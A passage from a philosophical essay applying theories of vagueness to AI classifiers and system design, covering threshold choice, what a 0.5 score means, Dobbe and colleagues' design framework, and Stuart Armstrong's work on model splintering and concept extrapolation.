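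Égré says that the choice of a threshold depends partly on utility, that is, on how good or bad the results are, so it concerns action more than meaning. Suppose the doorman's club uses a classifier and thinks that wrongly admitting a man is four times as bad as wrongly turning one away. The classifier should then admit a man only if the probability that he is tall is above 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which in Égré's model means a height of about 184.2 cm. If wrongly turning a man away were four times as bad instead, the threshold would be 0.2, or about 175.8 cm. The threshold moves by more than 8 cm although the meaning of "tall" has not changed. The calculation also assumes that admitting the man of 180 cm either is or isn't a mistake. An epistemicist accepts this, but a supervaluationist would say that it is not definitely one or the other.

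### What a score of 0.5 means

If half of the people who labelled pictures of 180 cm men called them tall, a good classifier trained with the usual methods will learn to give "tall" a score of about 0.5 for such a man. All the theories are compatible with treating the score as a prediction of how people will label him, but they differ on whether it gives any other information.

An epistemicist cannot adopt 0.5 as her credence that the man is tall just because half of the labellers say he is. If the hidden boundary were at the height at which 95 in 100 speakers call a man tall, he would not be tall. She needs some view about how use fixes meaning before she can use the score to decide how confident to be.

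For a supervaluationist, scores of 0.3 and 0.7 for "tall" may both indicate borderline cases, since some admissible lines make each man tall and others do not. She also has to allow for labelling mistakes, because a few people will mislabel even a man of two metres. A degree theorist may be able to read the score for a single label as a degree of truth, but this fails for combinations of labels. If a man is tall to degree 0.5, the usual rules give "he is both tall and not tall" a degree of truth of 0.5, while its probability is 0.

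Field's view does not fit the classifier, because he would have low credence both that the man is tall and that the man is not, whereas the classifier's two probabilities must add up to 1. Designers could add a third label, "borderline", but people would also disagree about where that label begins. On MacFarlane's view, the score might measure how much support a proposal to count the man as tall would get, and labellers who disagree could all be blameless.

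A score of 0.5 can also come from ordinary ignorance. Égré points out that judging whether "Safia is tall" typically involves uncertainty about both her height and the threshold for "tall". In his model, a man in a blurred photograph who is equally likely to be 170 or 190 cm tall would also get 0.5, but measuring him would nearly settle whether he is tall. So a system that may face hard cases should report uncertainty about the facts separately from uncertainty about the threshold.

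### Three theories and three ways of designing a system

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply theories of vagueness to the design of whole systems. They are mainly concerned with words like "safe", and argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what it means for a system to be safe. They match three positions, which they take from Ruth Chang, to three ways of getting feedback from people:

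| Position, as they describe it | Feedback it favours |
|---|---|
| Epistemicism: every property has a sharp boundary, and more information may help to reveal it | Preference learning: the system infers what people want from what they do |
| Semantic indeterminism: a concept is definite only as far as a community agrees about it | Equitable outcomes: designers measure and reduce bias between groups |
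| Ontic incomparabilism: nothing in the world favours one definition over another | Refusal: people reject the system as unsuitable |

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Designers who follow him treat what people want as a hidden fact, much as epistemicists treat the boundary of "tall". But Williamson thinks that we cannot find the boundary by collecting more information, so the epistemicist that Dobbe and colleagues describe is closer to a technological epistemicist. A machine built on Williamson's view would have to remain uncertain about borderline preferences. Preference learning also doesn't require sharp boundaries, since a system could learn that somebody's preferences are clear in some cases and unsettled in others.

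The second match is weaker. Dobbe and colleagues illustrate semantic indeterminism with Persians, Romans and Greeks who each draw the line for "heap" in a different place. This shows that communities can mean different things by a word, but each could still have an exact cutoff. Supervaluationists are concerned with cases where a single community has no exact cutoff. It is also unclear why supervaluationism should favour equitable outcomes. At most, it suggests that different mathematical definitions of fairness might all be admissible readings of "fair", and that designers should prefer a system that does better on all of them.

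Refusal doesn't follow from ontic incomparabilism either. Even if nothing favours one definition over another, that alone is not a reason to have no system, and somebody still has to decide whether to admit the man of 180 cm. People often have good reasons to reject a system, such as the harm it does, but these do not depend on a theory of vagueness. Dobbe and colleagues do not recommend any of the three kinds of feedback by itself, because they think each addresses only part of the problem.

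Their distinction between normative uncertainty and normative indeterminacy is more useful. *Normative uncertainty* arises when a system has not yet learned features of its environment that it must know to behave well. *Normative indeterminacy* arises when there are no prior standards or consensus, which leaves the designers' specification incomplete. More learning can help with uncertainty, but indeterminacy requires the people affected to discuss what the standard should be. An epistemicist would object that a lack of consensus does not show that there is no answer, but if nobody can find the answer, she may give the same practical advice.

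Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to ask which features a system leaves out and what this prevents anyone from questioning. For instance, a birth register with a single space for "mother" allows each child only one, so a system trained on it could not learn that anyone had ever doubted that a child has only one mother.

### Armstrong on concepts that come apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has written about unforeseen cases more directly than the others. He calls it *model splintering* when the concepts in one picture of the world break down in another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses its title to mean the ability to extend a concept safely from one context to a more general one. It argues that AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, requires this ability. A series of posts,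 also called *Concept Extrapolation*, argues that this is because training data is always insufficient. The old concept may hardly even make sense in the new situation, as when we try to define "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot learns to sort smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. During training, counting red things and counting smooth things always give the same total, but the counts differ once a furry red cube arrives. Armstrong would say that the robot's goal has splintered, because it has two natural extensions that conflict. The same thing happened to Edwin's word "ave", which could go on to mean either "bird" or "flying thing" once he had seen an aeroplane.

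In AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that when we extend a concept to new cases, there is sometimes "only one real inheritor of the old concept" and sometimes several. For example, remarks like "it feels hot today" led both to the physicists' definition of temperature, in terms of energy and entropy, and to the scientific study of how people feel heat. He adds that physics might mislead us because its extensions tend to be clear and unique. He has also said that if the usual features of happiness stopped occurring together, we would have to choose which of them to keep under the name, though counting statues of happy people would plainly be a bad choice. His position is close to supervaluationism, which excludes some extensions and leaves several open, and to the permissive views, which let us choose among those that remain.

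Other designers assume that there is a correct answer. In *inverse reward design*, they assume that one of the goals that could have produced a system's training signals is the true goal. The system can then choose the action whose lowest score under any of those goals is as high as possible. Armstrong recommends similar caution when a goal splinters, but he does not assume that one of its extensions was the true goal. A system could therefore behave in nearly the same way whichever view its designers held.

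"Count the red things except this one" also fits the robot's training, so Armstrong has to restrict his definition to *natural* extensions, roughly meaning simple ones. This excludes the midwife rule for "mother", but "natural" is about as vague as "admissible", and Armstrong accepts that it comes in degrees. The simplest rule can also be wrong. If the factory kept one red cube in a display case for visitors, the robot should leave it alone, but under the simplest rule the robot would sort it with the others.

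Armstrong wants systems to ask people for guidance when the systems' goals splinter. He says asking helps when people have preferences they have not spelled out, but that a system needs some other way to resolve the ambiguity when the preferences themselves are undefined. This is the right distinction for a system to draw, but asking does not always reveal which kind of case it is, as Edwin's confident but opposite answers show.

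### What would count as success?

According to an epistemicist, the man of 180 cm either is tall or is not, so a system that classifies him is either right or wrong, but nobody can check which. Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with people's labels, so a high score means only that the system agrees with people. If Williamson is right, the best the system can do is say that it does not know and give a reasonable credence. A technological epistemicist hopes that a system could find the answer, but it would have to use a method that we had some reason to trust. We could test part of such a method by giving the system only texts written before chemists could distinguish platinum from gold, and asking it how "gold" would apply to platinum. If it succeeded, we would know that it could predict later use, but not that later use was correct.

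If it is semantically indeterminate whether a man is tall, a system is wrong to present either "tall" or "not tall" as fact, and it should report that there is no answer. Since the range of borderline cases has no clear edge, the system can safely report this only about cases well inside it. For the rest, exact rules about when to refer a case would be easier to follow. Sometimes the system need not classify the man, because the same action is best on every admissible reading of "tall".

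On the permissive views, the system succeeds if it discloses that it is making a choice and chooses consistently. It should not classify one 180 cm applicant as tall and another as not tall on the same afternoon. A single speaker may classify the same case differently tomorrow, but people who depend on the same system can fairly complain if it treats them differently for no reason.

A system's choice also matters more than a speaker's. Kerr and Scharp imagine someone who learns from the app that her wall is lavender. She replies that it should be mauve and that she is going to call it mauve. If MacFarlane is right, she can treat the app's verdict as a proposal and decline it. But if millions of people defer to the same app, hardly anyone will decline, and its choices will become the rule, as a court's ruling does. The word would then have a sharper boundary only because the app had helped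 to create it.

Unger would say that nobody is tall, so the system could be useful but never right when it calls someone tall. Braun and Sider would accept its verdicts in clear cases as close enough to true.

A system can avoid taking sides by reporting more detail, such as "about half of English speakers would call a man of this height tall, and this club admits men from 183 cm". An epistemicist and a supervaluationist could both accept this if the figures are right. For the two mothers, the system could report which woman gave birth, which supplied the egg, what depends on the answer and who has the authority to decide. Someone still has to choose the club's rule or decide who the mother is, and Dobbe and colleagues are right that the people affected should have a way to object.
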